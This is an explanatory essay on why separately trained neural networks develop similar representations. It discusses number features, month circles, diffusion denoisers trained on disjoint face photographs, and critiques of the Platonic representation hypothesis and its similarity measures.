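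The readable last digit may also help a model learn addition. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models on addition, the one trained on ordinary text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers. But training on random numbers also kept the second model from learning other things about numbers, so the last digit may not explain the difference.

Deleting one kind of evidence from a text doesn't always remove a feature that depends on it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied the names of the months, which language models arrange in a circle. They trace the circle to how often words occur near each other. In their model, for words *i* and *j* associated with times of year *t*ᵢ and *t*ⱼ,

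$$P(i,j)=P(i)\,P(j)\,\bigl[1+K(t_i-t_j)\bigr]$$

The left side is the probability that the two words occur together. *K* depends only on the gap between their times of year, so January and February are related in the same way as July and August. Karkada and colleagues prove that a pattern like this, which depends only on distance around a cycle, arranges word vectors in a circle.

They then took a table of how often 25,000 words occur together in Wikipedia and removed every entry that paired two months. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also an ordinary verb.) The removal changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, and the table still included many seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach", so the order of the months can be recovered from such words. Using the words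 "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, in place of seasonal words did not work.

If Karkada and colleagues had stopped at the deletion, they might have concluded that the circle does not depend on how words occur together. Fu and colleagues' random numbers avoid this problem because they remove every connection between a number and its context at once.

### Models that learned only addition

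Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on sums, starting from random weights. The probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect with either optimizer when the numbers had up to nine digits, but stayed near chance when all numbers and sums were below 1,000. With these smaller numbers, the spectrum varied with the optimizer and the seed. Of the two models trained with AdamW, one eventually learned to add pairs it hadn't seen and the other never did.

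The tokenizer explains the difference. It divides long numbers into groups of three digits, so 1,700 + 2,600 = 4,300 becomes the tokens 1 and 700, 2 and 600, and 4 and 300. To get the last token, the model has to add 700 and 600 and drop the thousand. In general, each token of the answer is

$$c=(a+b+\gamma)\bmod 1000$$

where *a* and *b* are the corresponding tokens of the two numbers, γ is 1 if there is a carry and 0 if not, and "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, the last digit of *c* depends only on γ and the last digits of *a* and *b*. Sums below 1,000 never require the model to drop a thousand, so it can learn them in other ways.

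To check this, Fu and colleagues trained models on the same six-digit sums with two tokenizers. The models learned the periodic features when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens.

The base of the number system also mattered. In models trained on sums in base 15, the probes worked for periods 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, they failed. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can break addition in base 10 or 15 into smaller problems because 10 = 2 × 5 and 15 = 3 × 5, whereas 16 is a power of a single prime. This explanation fits the three bases but looks incomplete. The last digit of a sum in base 16 also determines whether the sum is even, so by the reasoning that explains period 2 in base 10, a model should have learned it in base 16 too.

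### Environment or ancestor

Fu and colleagues describe the shared number features as convergent evolution and compare them to the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods (squid, octopuses and their relatives). On this view, the training data and the tokenizer are an environment, and each network adapts to it separately.

Training text doesn't contain embeddings, so each network has to develop its own. Some networks develop embeddings from which a number's last digit can be read, and others don't, even when trained on identical text. The best evidence that networks develop this feature independently is that a model trained on web pages and a model trained only on long sums both learn it, although they have no training examples in common. Both models use base 10 and a tokenizer that groups digits in threes, so the two cases are not fully independent.

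The spikes are harder to describe as adaptation. They are already present in the spectrum of how often each number appears in the training text, so a network that reproduces those frequencies reproduces the spikes too. Two networks that share the spikes are more like two scribes who copied the same mistake from one manuscript. Scholars treat such a mistake as evidence of a common source, much as biologists treat homologous traits as evidence of a common ancestor. The LSTM is the clearest case, because its spectrum closely resembles that of the number frequencies and it seems to have learned little else about numbers.

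Networks can therefore copy some traits from the same text that they adapt to in developing others. Whether a similarity between networks is homologous or convergent depends on which trait one compares, as it does with the wings of birds and bats.

### A different corpus about the same world

One possible test is whether models trained on a different collection of text about the same world would still learn the feature. If they would, the feature probably reflects something outside the text, and it makes sense to call the data an environment. Otherwise, the models more likely copied the feature from the text.

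The easiest version of this test is to change the documents but not the language. Fu and colleagues examined pretrained models that had learned from different collections of documents, and all the models had the spikes. But these collections overlap, and their writers have the same habits with numbers.

Changing the language is a harder test. *The compositional nature of number concepts* (Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2025) measured how often the numbers from 1 to 99 appear in books in English, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and French. The logarithms of the frequencies had a correlation of at least 0.97 between any two languages. Multiples of 10, 5, 3 and 2 were more common than their size alone would predict, but multiples of 7 were not. *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words* (Dehaene and Mehler, 1992) had already found peaks at numbers such as 10, 12, 15,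 20, 50 and 100 in seven languages. Neither study trained models, but since frequencies alone can produce the spikes, models trained on Russian or French should have them too.

Galton's problem also applies here. All six of Pajot and colleagues' languages are Indo-European, and their speakers have exchanged books, goods and customs for centuries, so the six are not independent cases of counting in tens. But decimal counting is also old in unrelated language families, and a likely reason is that people have ten fingers. It may therefore have arisen several times.

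The most revealing test would be a corpus that uses a different number base. According to *Numeral Bases*, a chapter in WALS, an atlas of the world's languages, Ekari, spoken in Papua, uses base 60, while Kobon, spoken in Papua New Guinea, has no arithmetic base and counts along parts of the body. Which numbers are round depends on the base. Woodin and colleagues point out that even in English, 15 and 30 may be round numbers for minutes, and 90 and 180 for angles. A large corpus by people who counted in sixties would probably have spikes at different periods, and models trained on it should have them too. Fu and colleagues' results in base 15 support this, though they come from sums rather than ordinary text.

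The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 would therefore probably stay in place if the language changed but move if the base changed, even if people were describing the same world with the same quantities. Pajot and colleagues likewise call the frequencies a "cultural fact" rather than a fact about the natural environment. One of their examples is the centipede, which is named for a hundred legs in English and a thousand in French (*mille-pattes*), although some species have as few as 28.

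The circle of months would probably pass even this test. A language with a different calendar might have 13 months instead of 12, but snow and harvests would still come once a year, so the months could still be ordered by the seasonal words that occur near them. In Australian text, "beach" should occur near "December" and "ski" near "August", so the seasonal words would move halfway round the circle while the months stayed in the same order.

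The criterion depends on what counts as the same world, which is a weakness. If the world includes human customs, counting in tens is as much a part of it as winter, and the spikes pass the test. It is therefore more useful to describe which changes a feature survives than to give a single yes or no. For example, the readable last digit survives the change from web pages to long sums, but not the change to base 15.

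Remainders after division by 7 might be a better candidate for a feature that reflects arithmetic itself, because unlike a number's last digit, they don't depend on the base in which the number is written. Fu and colleagues' own models and most of the pretrained models they tested did no better than chance on this remainder. DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest at 671 billion parameters, had a κ of 84.4. Nobody yet knows how it learned this, and we can't tell from one model whether others would learn the same from different text.

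Researchers more often change the examples but keep the same kind of data, for instance by training two networks on separate sets of photographs. If both networks learn the same feature, the similarity can't come from particular examples that both saw. But a habit common to everyone who wrote the text or took the photographs would still affect both networks.

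## Image denoisers trained on separate photographs

In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs. When the sets were large enough, the two networks in a pair generated almost identical new faces.

### Denoisers and diffusion models

A denoiser is a network that receives a picture with random noise added to every pixel and estimates the original. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error of its estimates on noisy versions of known photographs. Many originals could have produced the same noisy picture, and the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of these originals, weighted by how probable each one is.

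A diffusion model uses a denoiser to create new pictures. It starts from pure noise, moves a small step towards the denoiser's estimate, and repeats this until a clean picture remains. The direction of each step comes from the score:

$$s(y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]-y}{\sigma^2}$$

Here *y* is the noisy picture, 𝔼[*x* | *y*] is the best estimate of the original *x*, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The score points in the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture would most increase its probability. A network that can compute the score at every noise level has in effect learned which pictures are probable.

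A network that fitted its training set perfectly could only copy the training pictures, because it would treat them as the only possible originals. In an invented example, each picture is a single pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and two networks with different training sets both receive a noisy pixel of 0.6.

| Noise (σ) | Estimate after training on 0.2 and 0.8 | Estimate after training on 0.3 and 0.7 |
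|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

At high noise, the noisy pixel carries little information about the original, so both networks output roughly the average of their training set, which is 0.5 in both cases. At low noise, each network's output moves towards the nearest picture in its own training set. Two perfectly fitted networks would therefore generate different pictures. If the outputs of real networks agree, something must have stopped the networks from fitting their training sets exactly.

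### From copying to agreement

Kadkhodaie and colleagues used celebrity photographs from the CelebA collection, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. They removed near-duplicates, defined as pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and trained pairs of networks on sets of 1 to 100,000 photographs each. Both networks in a pair then generated pictures from the same noise. This noise is an input, like a test photograph, and is separate from a network's random starting weights.

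With up to 100 photographs, each network produced near copies of its own training pictures. With 1,000, the results still resembled training pictures but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, and it no longer resembled the photographs in either set. The same thing happened with pictures of bedrooms and with a second convolutional design. In some cases, though, the two networks produced different faces from the same noise.

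Agreement between networks trained on the same photographs would have been weaker evidence. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* that such networks generate the same new pictures when trained on many photographs. They also agree when trained on few, but only because they have all memorized the same training set. Using separate sets distinguishes the two cases, because networks that memorize different photographs can't agree.

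In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a very simple two-layer denoiser on photographs of faces. Its weights contained the faces themselves when it was trained on five of them, but general patterns of variation among faces when it was trained on 10,000.

Whether two networks generate the same pictures also depends on how long they are trained. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained two networks on separate sets of only 2,048 CelebA faces and compared them throughout training. Early on, the two generated nearly identical pictures. Later they began to memorize, and their pictures became less like each other's and more like their own training photographs. In other experiments, Favero and colleagues found that the amount of training before memorization begins is roughly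 proportional to the size of the training set.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared their networks only at the end of training. Some pairs that differed by then, because each network had come to copy its own training photographs, may have learned much the same thing earlier.

### Disagreement at low noise

Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the experiment with two sets of 100,000 faces and got the same main result, which also held with two other training objectives. They then tested the networks on photographs with only a little noise added. The less noise there was, the more the two networks differed in how they removed it. At the lowest noise level (σ = 0.001), the cosine similarity between their scores was only 0.55.

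This disagreement is much smaller than it sounds, because σ = 0.001 is a thousandth of the range from black to white. An ordinary image file can't record differences that small, and the cleaned-up pictures still looked alike. The networks were also bad at removing such faint noise. When σ was below about 0.05, their output was further from the clean photograph than the noisy input was. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from errors specific to each network rather than from differences in their training photographs. Comparing two networks trained on the same 100,000 faces would help to separate these causes.

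Still, we should expect the choice of training photographs to matter most at low noise, where the two training sets led to different answers in the one-pixel example. Favero and colleagues also locate memorization at low noise, where a network that fit its training data perfectly would differ most from one that had learned the true distribution. Networks trained on separate photographs agree about what faces look like in general but less about the finest details, so it is too strong to say that they learn the same function.

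### Shared statistics

The experiment rules out copying particular photographs as the reason for the agreement, but the networks still weren't independent. Both sets came from one collection, assembled by the same people in the same way, and both networks had the same architecture. CelebA also contains many pictures of each celebrity, so the same person could appear in both sets even after near-duplicates were removed.

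Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found that very simple properties of the collection explain much of the agreement. They considered a denoiser that can only learn the average picture and how pixels vary together. For a single pixel with average *m* and variance *v*, its estimate is

$$m+\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}\,(y-m)$$

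Suppose one set of photographs has an average of 0.50 and a variance of 0.040 at this pixel, and the other has 0.51 and 0.041. If σ is 0.2 and the noisy pixel is 0.9, the estimates are 0.70 and 0.71. Two large random samples from one collection will nearly always have similar averages and variances, so they will produce similar denoisers even if they share no photographs.

Wang and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a transformer on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces. All four networks generated similar pictures from the same noise, and the pictures also resembled the output of the simple denoiser. Comparing different architectures is a stricter test than comparing two copies of one, and it rules out inherited weights, because a convolutional network and a transformer can't start from the same weights.

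The researchers then deliberately divided the photographs so that the two sets had different averages or variances. Networks trained on these sets agreed much less, which is good evidence that shared statistics cause much of the agreement. Shared statistics don't explain all of it, since real networks trained on separate sets differed by much more than the theory for the simple denoiser predicts.

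Simple statistics of the training data are enough to produce much of the agreement between denoisers, as with the number spikes in language models. Both networks learned these statistics from samples of the same collection, whether one calls the statistics an ancestor or an environment.

### Harmonic patterns

The architecture also influences what a denoiser learns. Near any given picture, the denoisers that Kadkhodaie and colleagues studied can be written as

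$$f(y)=\sum_k \lambda_k\,\langle y,e_k\rangle\,e_k$$

Each *e*ₖ is a pattern the size of the whole picture, and ⟨*y*, *e*ₖ⟩ measures how much of that pattern the noisy picture contains. The factor λₖ determines how much of it the denoiser keeps. A value near 1 preserves the pattern, and a value near 0 removes it as noise.

In networks trained on faces, the patterns were waves that ran along the outlines of the face and across its smooth areas. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. Such waves describe photographs well, so the networks might have learned them from the data. To test whether the architecture also favours them, the researchers trained networks on pictures that other patterns describe better.

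One set contained plain discs that varied in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, and the brightness of the disc and of the background. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps five patterns, one for each kind of variation, and removes everything else. The network learned close matches for these five but also kept waves along the edge of the disc and across the background. The waves let some noise through, which made the results worse. An even simpler set contained a single face at different brightnesses. One pattern would have been enough, but the network again kept additional waves.

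Nothing in these pictures makes the extra waves useful, so the waves must come from the architecture or the training method. They are therefore better evidence of a common source than a useful trait would be, as with the forelimb bones of birds and bats.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues also rearranged the pixels of 100,000 faces in the same random way for every picture. This lost no information, because an ideal denoiser could put the pixels back in order, remove the noise and rearrange them again. But the network did much worse than on ordinary faces. Convolutional networks rely on relationships between neighbouring pixels, and the rearrangement had moved neighbours apart.

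Even so, when the researchers put the pixels back in order, this network's learned patterns were still waves that followed the face, though rougher ones. The architecture is very unlikely to have produced these waves, because the outlines of the face did not run through neighbouring pixels in the shuffled images. The waves in ordinary face denoisers therefore probably come from both the architecture and the photographs.

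None of these experiments compared pairs of networks, so they can't show how much of the agreement between face denoisers comes from their design. The harmonic patterns don't seem to be necessary for this agreement. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) reports that diffusion transformers do not learn them, yet the transformers that Wang and colleagues trained agreed with convolutional networks. The two designs may still share a more general bias, because *On Inductive Biases* also found that transformers generalize better when they concentrate on nearby parts of the picture.

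Agreement across architectures also has limits. Zhang, Zhou and co-workers compared diffusion models trained on the same small photographs and found that, for any two models, at least 70% of the pictures they generated matched closely. But when the models filled in missing parts of pictures, convolutional networks and transformers agreed much less with each other than with networks of their own kind.

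### Why other image generators disagree

Zhang, Zhou and co-workers found no such agreement among GANs and VAEs, which are image generators that turn a list of random numbers directly into a picture. They conclude that these models fail to learn the true distribution of pictures, but the lack of agreement doesn't show this. As Wang and colleagues explain, rotating the space of random numbers in a GAN or VAE doesn't change the range of pictures it produces, so two such models could generate exactly the same pictures from different random numbers.

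In a diffusion model, the noise covers the picture pixel by pixel, so its coordinates have a fixed meaning and outputs from the same noise can be compared directly. Other generators need to be aligned first because their input coordinates are arbitrary, like the numbering of hidden units in a language model.

### Stricter tests and language models

A stricter version of the experiment would take the two sets of photographs from different collections. One network could learn from celebrity portraits and the other from family snapshots that different people took in another country. The two networks should also have different architectures. If they still agreed, the agreement would more likely reflect something about faces than the habits of whoever assembled CelebA. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, since a difference in lighting or cropping alone might cause it.

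The experiment is hard to repeat with ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. They usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so no single noisy input determines the whole text. Some language models do use diffusion, and Favero and colleagues found that one of these also learned general patterns before it began copying its training text. But the study measured how much each model copied and didn't test whether models trained on separate texts agreed.

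The closest test on language models compares their representations instead. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small GPT-style models on either Shakespeare or simple children's stories. They cut the text into 80 blocks and varied how many of each model's training blocks were shared with the other, from none to all, while keeping the amount of training text the same. CKA generally rose with the overlap, including on Wikipedia text that neither model had trained on.

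Shared examples therefore contribute to similarity between language models. But even when two models had no training blocks in common, they had the same architecture and could learn from the same author, or even from different parts of the same play. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no agreed CKA score above which two models count as strongly aligned.

They also showed that the task affects similarity when the examples are identical. They trained two image classifiers on pictures that each contained a coloured shape and a digit, one to name the shape and the other to name the digit. The more the two sets of labels had in common, the more similar the classifiers' representations became. So if two networks are trained on separate data but given the same task, the shared task could still make them similar.

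*Lost but not erased* (2026) uses pairs of speech models trained on different languages, with no recordings in common, to estimate the lowest similarity one should expect. These models may still be somewhat similar because they perform the same task and some speech sounds are much alike across languages. A study of text models could use the same kind of baseline.

Even the basic version of the experiment cannot be run on the largest existing models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) says that models at this scale cannot have completely independent training data, because Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping collections of web pages, books and code. The paper still calls such models "independently trained", meaning that their designs and training methods differ and that their developers selected the data separately.

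## Language and vision models: convergence or shared measurement and data

A language model and a vision model learn from different kinds of data, so a similarity between them looks like better evidence of independent origins than a similarity between two language models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports such similarities and proposes that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces".

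The Platonic representation hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world. According to the hypothesis, networks that learn enough from either will come to represent how likely events in that world are to occur together.

Huh and colleagues use "convergence" for similarity that grows as models become larger and more capable. That trend doesn't establish convergence in the biological sense, because models could grow more alike if their developers increasingly use the same data and designs.

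### Mutual nearest neighbours

To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model, then checked whether the two models placed the same items close together. Their main measure lists the *k* nearest neighbours of each item in both models and counts how many appear on both lists:

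$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{k}$$

Here *n* is the number of items, and *N* with its subscript and superscript is the set of item *i*'s *k* nearest neighbours in model *X* or *Y*. In an invented example, each model places five items along a single line, and *k* is 1.

| Item | Position in vision model | Nearest neighbour | Position in language model | Nearest neighbour | Match? |
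|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | dog | 0 | dog | yes |
| Dog | 2 | cat | 1 | cat | yes |
| Horse | 5 | dog | 6 | bus | no |
| Car | 11 | bus | 13 | bus | yes |
| Bus | 12 | car | 9 | horse | no |

Three of the five neighbours match, so the score is 0.6. Two unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.25 here.

Scores between language and vision models were higher when the language model was better at predicting text and when the vision model was better. The highest score was about 0.16, which means the two models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours. With 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours each, chance is about 0.01, so the models agreed far more than unrelated ones would. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

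They found a similar trend among 78 vision models with various architectures, training objectives and datasets. The models that did well on more visual tasks were more similar to each other than the weaker models were.

### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why networks should converge:

- **Multitask scaling:** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so a network that learns more tasks has fewer options.
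- **Capacity:** If there is one best representation, a larger network is more likely to get close to it.
- **Simplicity bias:** Training tends to produce simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

The bias towards simple solutions matters because a larger network can also fit the same data in more ways. Without that bias, increasing the size of networks might make them less alike.

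The multitask argument comes from philosophical work on models of the brain. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, call it the contravariance principle. For networks of a given size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other. Similarly, far fewer smooth curves pass close to twenty given points than to two.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of this principle in *Contravariance Theory*. They consider networks whose hidden units output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Each unit's output therefore has a kink where its input crosses zero. Suppose a linear formula, a weighted sum plus a constant, converts one network's activity into the other's both before and after the kinks. Linear formulas can't create or remove kinks, so the kinks must occur in the same places.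 Every unit that affects the result then has a counterpart in the other network. If the task requires at least 60 of the 100 units in a layer, at least 60% of the units must match one to one.

They also prove that networks that match in the last layer must match in the earlier layers too, provided that the networks have no more units than a hard task requires. If real networks met these conditions, their ancestry would hardly matter, because any two solutions would be alike.

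Current language models don't seem to come close. Gurnee and colleagues found few matching neurons even between copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random seeds. The theorems also assume that both networks have similar layers and receive the same inputs, so they don't apply to a vision model given a picture and a language model given its caption.

### Scores that grow with model size

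A similarity score can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify layer width and the number of layers as two causes.

Wide layers raise CKA because chance correlations between their units add up. If two layers of *d* units contain only random numbers, CKA for *n* inputs is approximately

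$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

In the comparison by Gröger and colleagues, the ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. Pure noise would score about 0.16 at the low end and 0.89 at the high end. Trained networks' activity usually varies mostly in a few directions, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the highest score, which tends to be higher by chance alone when the models have more layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

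Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one. They recalculate the highest score across all layers, repeat this many times, and find the threshold *t* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$S_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{S-t}{1-t},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and any score below the threshold becomes 0.

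They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each kind of score correlated with the language model's ability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of items, but not for those that compare nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are close together but not on the distances between them. They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with identical arrangements would also have identical neighbours.

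Shuffling the captions breaks every connection between the pictures and their captions, whatever the source of that connection. A score that is still above chance after calibration therefore doesn't show whether the two models' agreement comes from learning about the world or from training on overlapping collections of web pages.

### Agreement beyond near neighbours

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison had changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour scores are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference might explain why the trend disappeared under CKA.

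They separated the two with a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they connected all the items with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then calculated the fraction of links the two trees share. In the five-item example, the vision model's tree is cat–dog–horse–car–bus and the language model's is cat–dog–horse–bus–car. The trees share three of their four links, so the score is 0.75.

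After calibration, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the scores generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that models also converge on global structure. They found the same result with 143 pairs of video and language models.

However, a spanning tree is a poor test of global structure because it always contains the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may partly explain why the tree scores and neighbour scores were so closely correlated (0.968). In the example, horse–car is the only link in the vision model's tree that does not join an item to its nearest neighbour, and it is the only one missing from the language model's tree. Leaving out the nearest-neighbour links would make the test stricter.

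You and colleagues also required the distances to agree. They gave each shared link a weight of *r*<sup>1/τ</sup>, where *r* is the shorter of the two models' rescaled distances divided by the longer. A smaller τ makes the test stricter.

| τ | Weight of a link if *r* is 0.9 | Neighbour score that remains | Tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
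| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test would have lowered the scores in any case. These figures are roughly what one would expect if the two distances for a shared link typically differed by 10 to 20%. A difference that small is weak evidence of agreement, because most distances in a space with thousands of dimensions are similar anyway. The scores' increase with model size also faded as the test became stricter, which is better evidence against convergence on distances.

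### Untrained networks

Models may also resemble each other because of their design. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and the available hardware could lead developers to build similar systems. One way to estimate the effect of design is to compare networks before training, when they have learned nothing.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, did this with 14 language models from eight families, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture, and that training makes them less alike.

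Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, made the same comparison for one pair of models, Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, and got a different result for nearest neighbours.

| Study | Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang | CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Usama and Chang | Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.592 | 0.435 |
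| Cárdenas Piepereit | CKA | 0.81 to 0.82 | 0.013 to 0.015 |
| Cárdenas Piepereit | Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.05 to 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.30 |

The high CKA scores for untrained networks may mostly reflect the width of their layers. Usama and Chang used 800 inputs and models with roughly 1,500 to 5,000 units per layer. At those sizes, pure noise would score between about 0.66 and 0.86. Cárdenas Piepereit used only 24 pairs of concepts, for which noise would score over 0.9.

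Width can't explain the nearest-neighbour scores in the same way. The score expected by chance in the study by Usama and Chang is below 0.01, so their untrained models placed many of the same problems close together, probably because an untrained network still preserves some information about its input. Two problems that share many words will tend to produce similar activity in any transformer, even with random weights. The baseline therefore measures the similarity of the inputs as well as the effect of design.

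This could also explain why the two studies disagree. Cárdenas Piepereit chose concepts that didn't resemble each other in wording, so an untrained network had little surface similarity to pick up. Running both sets of inputs through the same models would test this explanation.

Even a reliable untrained baseline couldn't show why trained models are alike, because training may remove one similarity and create another. Two trained models could be less alike than two untrained ones and still owe their similarity to training. A more direct test would compare a trained model with an untrained model of a different family. If trained models are alike because of what their design does to the input, this mixed pair should be about as similar as two trained models.

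Neither study included vision models, so their baselines don't apply directly to the main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis. Architecture alone is also a poor explanation for that evidence. Two untrained networks can be given the same sentence as input, but the pixels of a cat photograph have almost nothing in common with the letters of its caption, so networks have to learn the connection between them.

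### Architectural families and difficult problems

Cárdenas Piepereit also compared trained models from different architectural families. Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral process text from left to right, while the part of FLAN-T5 he studied can use words on both sides of each position. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.16 to 0.42 among the left-to-right models and at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. Since the three left-to-right models came from different companies, he suggests that architecture predicts similarity better than developer or data source does.

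The evidence for this is thin. Nearest-neighbour scores did not separate the two groups (0.19 to 0.43 compared with 0.10 to 0.40), and he considers them more reliable than CKA, which a few unusually active units distort. He tested only four models, none with more than about 7 billion parameters, and could compute the untrained baseline for just one pair. FLAN-T5 also differs from the others in its training task and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture. AI agents ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction, which is another reason for independent replication.

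Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (nearest-neighbour score 0.645) than on problems that most of them solved (0.584). This is another result that fits poorly with the Platonic hypothesis, because if models converge by representing reality correctly, they should be most alike on problems they can solve.

The pattern varied by subject. By CKA, models were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones in science and popular misconceptions, more alike on easy problems in mathematics, and almost equally alike on both in common sense. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics has fewer correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. This explanation again uses the contravariance principle, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The comparisons by subject also use small sets of problems, on which CKA is least reliable.

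### The same events in pictures and text

People often publish photographs and text together, and they choose what to photograph and what to write about for similar reasons. A vision model and a language model can therefore learn from records of the same things even if their training sets have no files in common.

Huh and colleagues' own theory shows why this matters. They analyse a network that learns to distinguish observations made close together in time from unrelated ones. In an idealized world, the similarity it assigns to two observations *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

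$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. If pictures and words both record every event without losing information, these probabilities are the same for both. A network trained on either will then learn the same similarities.

However, the probabilities describe events that people recorded, which may not be typical of the world. Suppose that beaches and parasols each appear in 10% of all moments, and both appear in 8%. They occur together 0.08/(0.1 × 0.1) = 8 times as often as they would by chance. If people record beach scenes four times as often as other scenes, the ratio in their records falls to about 3. If photographers and writers both do this, models trained on their photographs and text would agree on about 3, although the true figure is 8. We therefore can't use the theory to distinguish a shared model of reality from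 a shared model of what people record.

Huh and colleagues tested the theory on colours. They arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in CIFAR-10 photographs, and the result roughly matched the arrangements in language models. Captions are unlikely to explain the match, because the method used only pixels. But cameras record red, green and blue light to suit human vision, and people rely on the same vision when they name colours. The match may therefore come partly from a shared way of measuring colour.

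Several other results show how language can get into the comparison between pictures and text:

- CLIP models, which learn by matching pictures with captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did. Their agreement fell after further training to classify ImageNet pictures.
- Some of the other vision models learned from ImageNet labels, which are words that people assigned to pictures. Others, such as DINOv2, learned without labels, so labels can't explain all the agreement.
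- The test captions came from Wikipedia, which many language models are trained on. Some of the models had probably already read the captions, along with the articles around them.

Huh and colleagues also found that longer and more detailed captions increased the agreement. They expected this, because a detailed caption contains more of the information in the picture. But the agreement would also increase if both models had learned from overlapping records, so the result doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

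Li and colleagues found that image models, too, were generally more similar when their training data overlapped more, especially when the models also shared a task. But the researchers varied the overlap only within one kind of data at a time. None of these studies measures or removes the overlap between a vision model's training data and a language model's, so the strongest alternative to the Platonic hypothesis remains untested.

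A suitable experiment would train a vision model without labels on footage from automatic cameras, such as those on cars or in nature reserves, which nobody selected to illustrate a text. The language model could learn from books published before photography was invented. Both datasets would still include horses, rivers and snow. If the two models grouped such things about as similarly as ordinary models of the same size and ability do, shared captions and shared habits of photography could not be the main cause of the similarity. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because the datasets would also cover different subjects.

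### Which version survives

| Version of the hypothesis | Random pairing | Untrained networks | Separate records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better models agree more on the whole arrangement of items | Largely fails | Untrained language models score higher, perhaps because of layer width | Not tested |
| Better models agree more on which items are close together | Survives | Results conflict for language models, with no test on vision models | Not tested |
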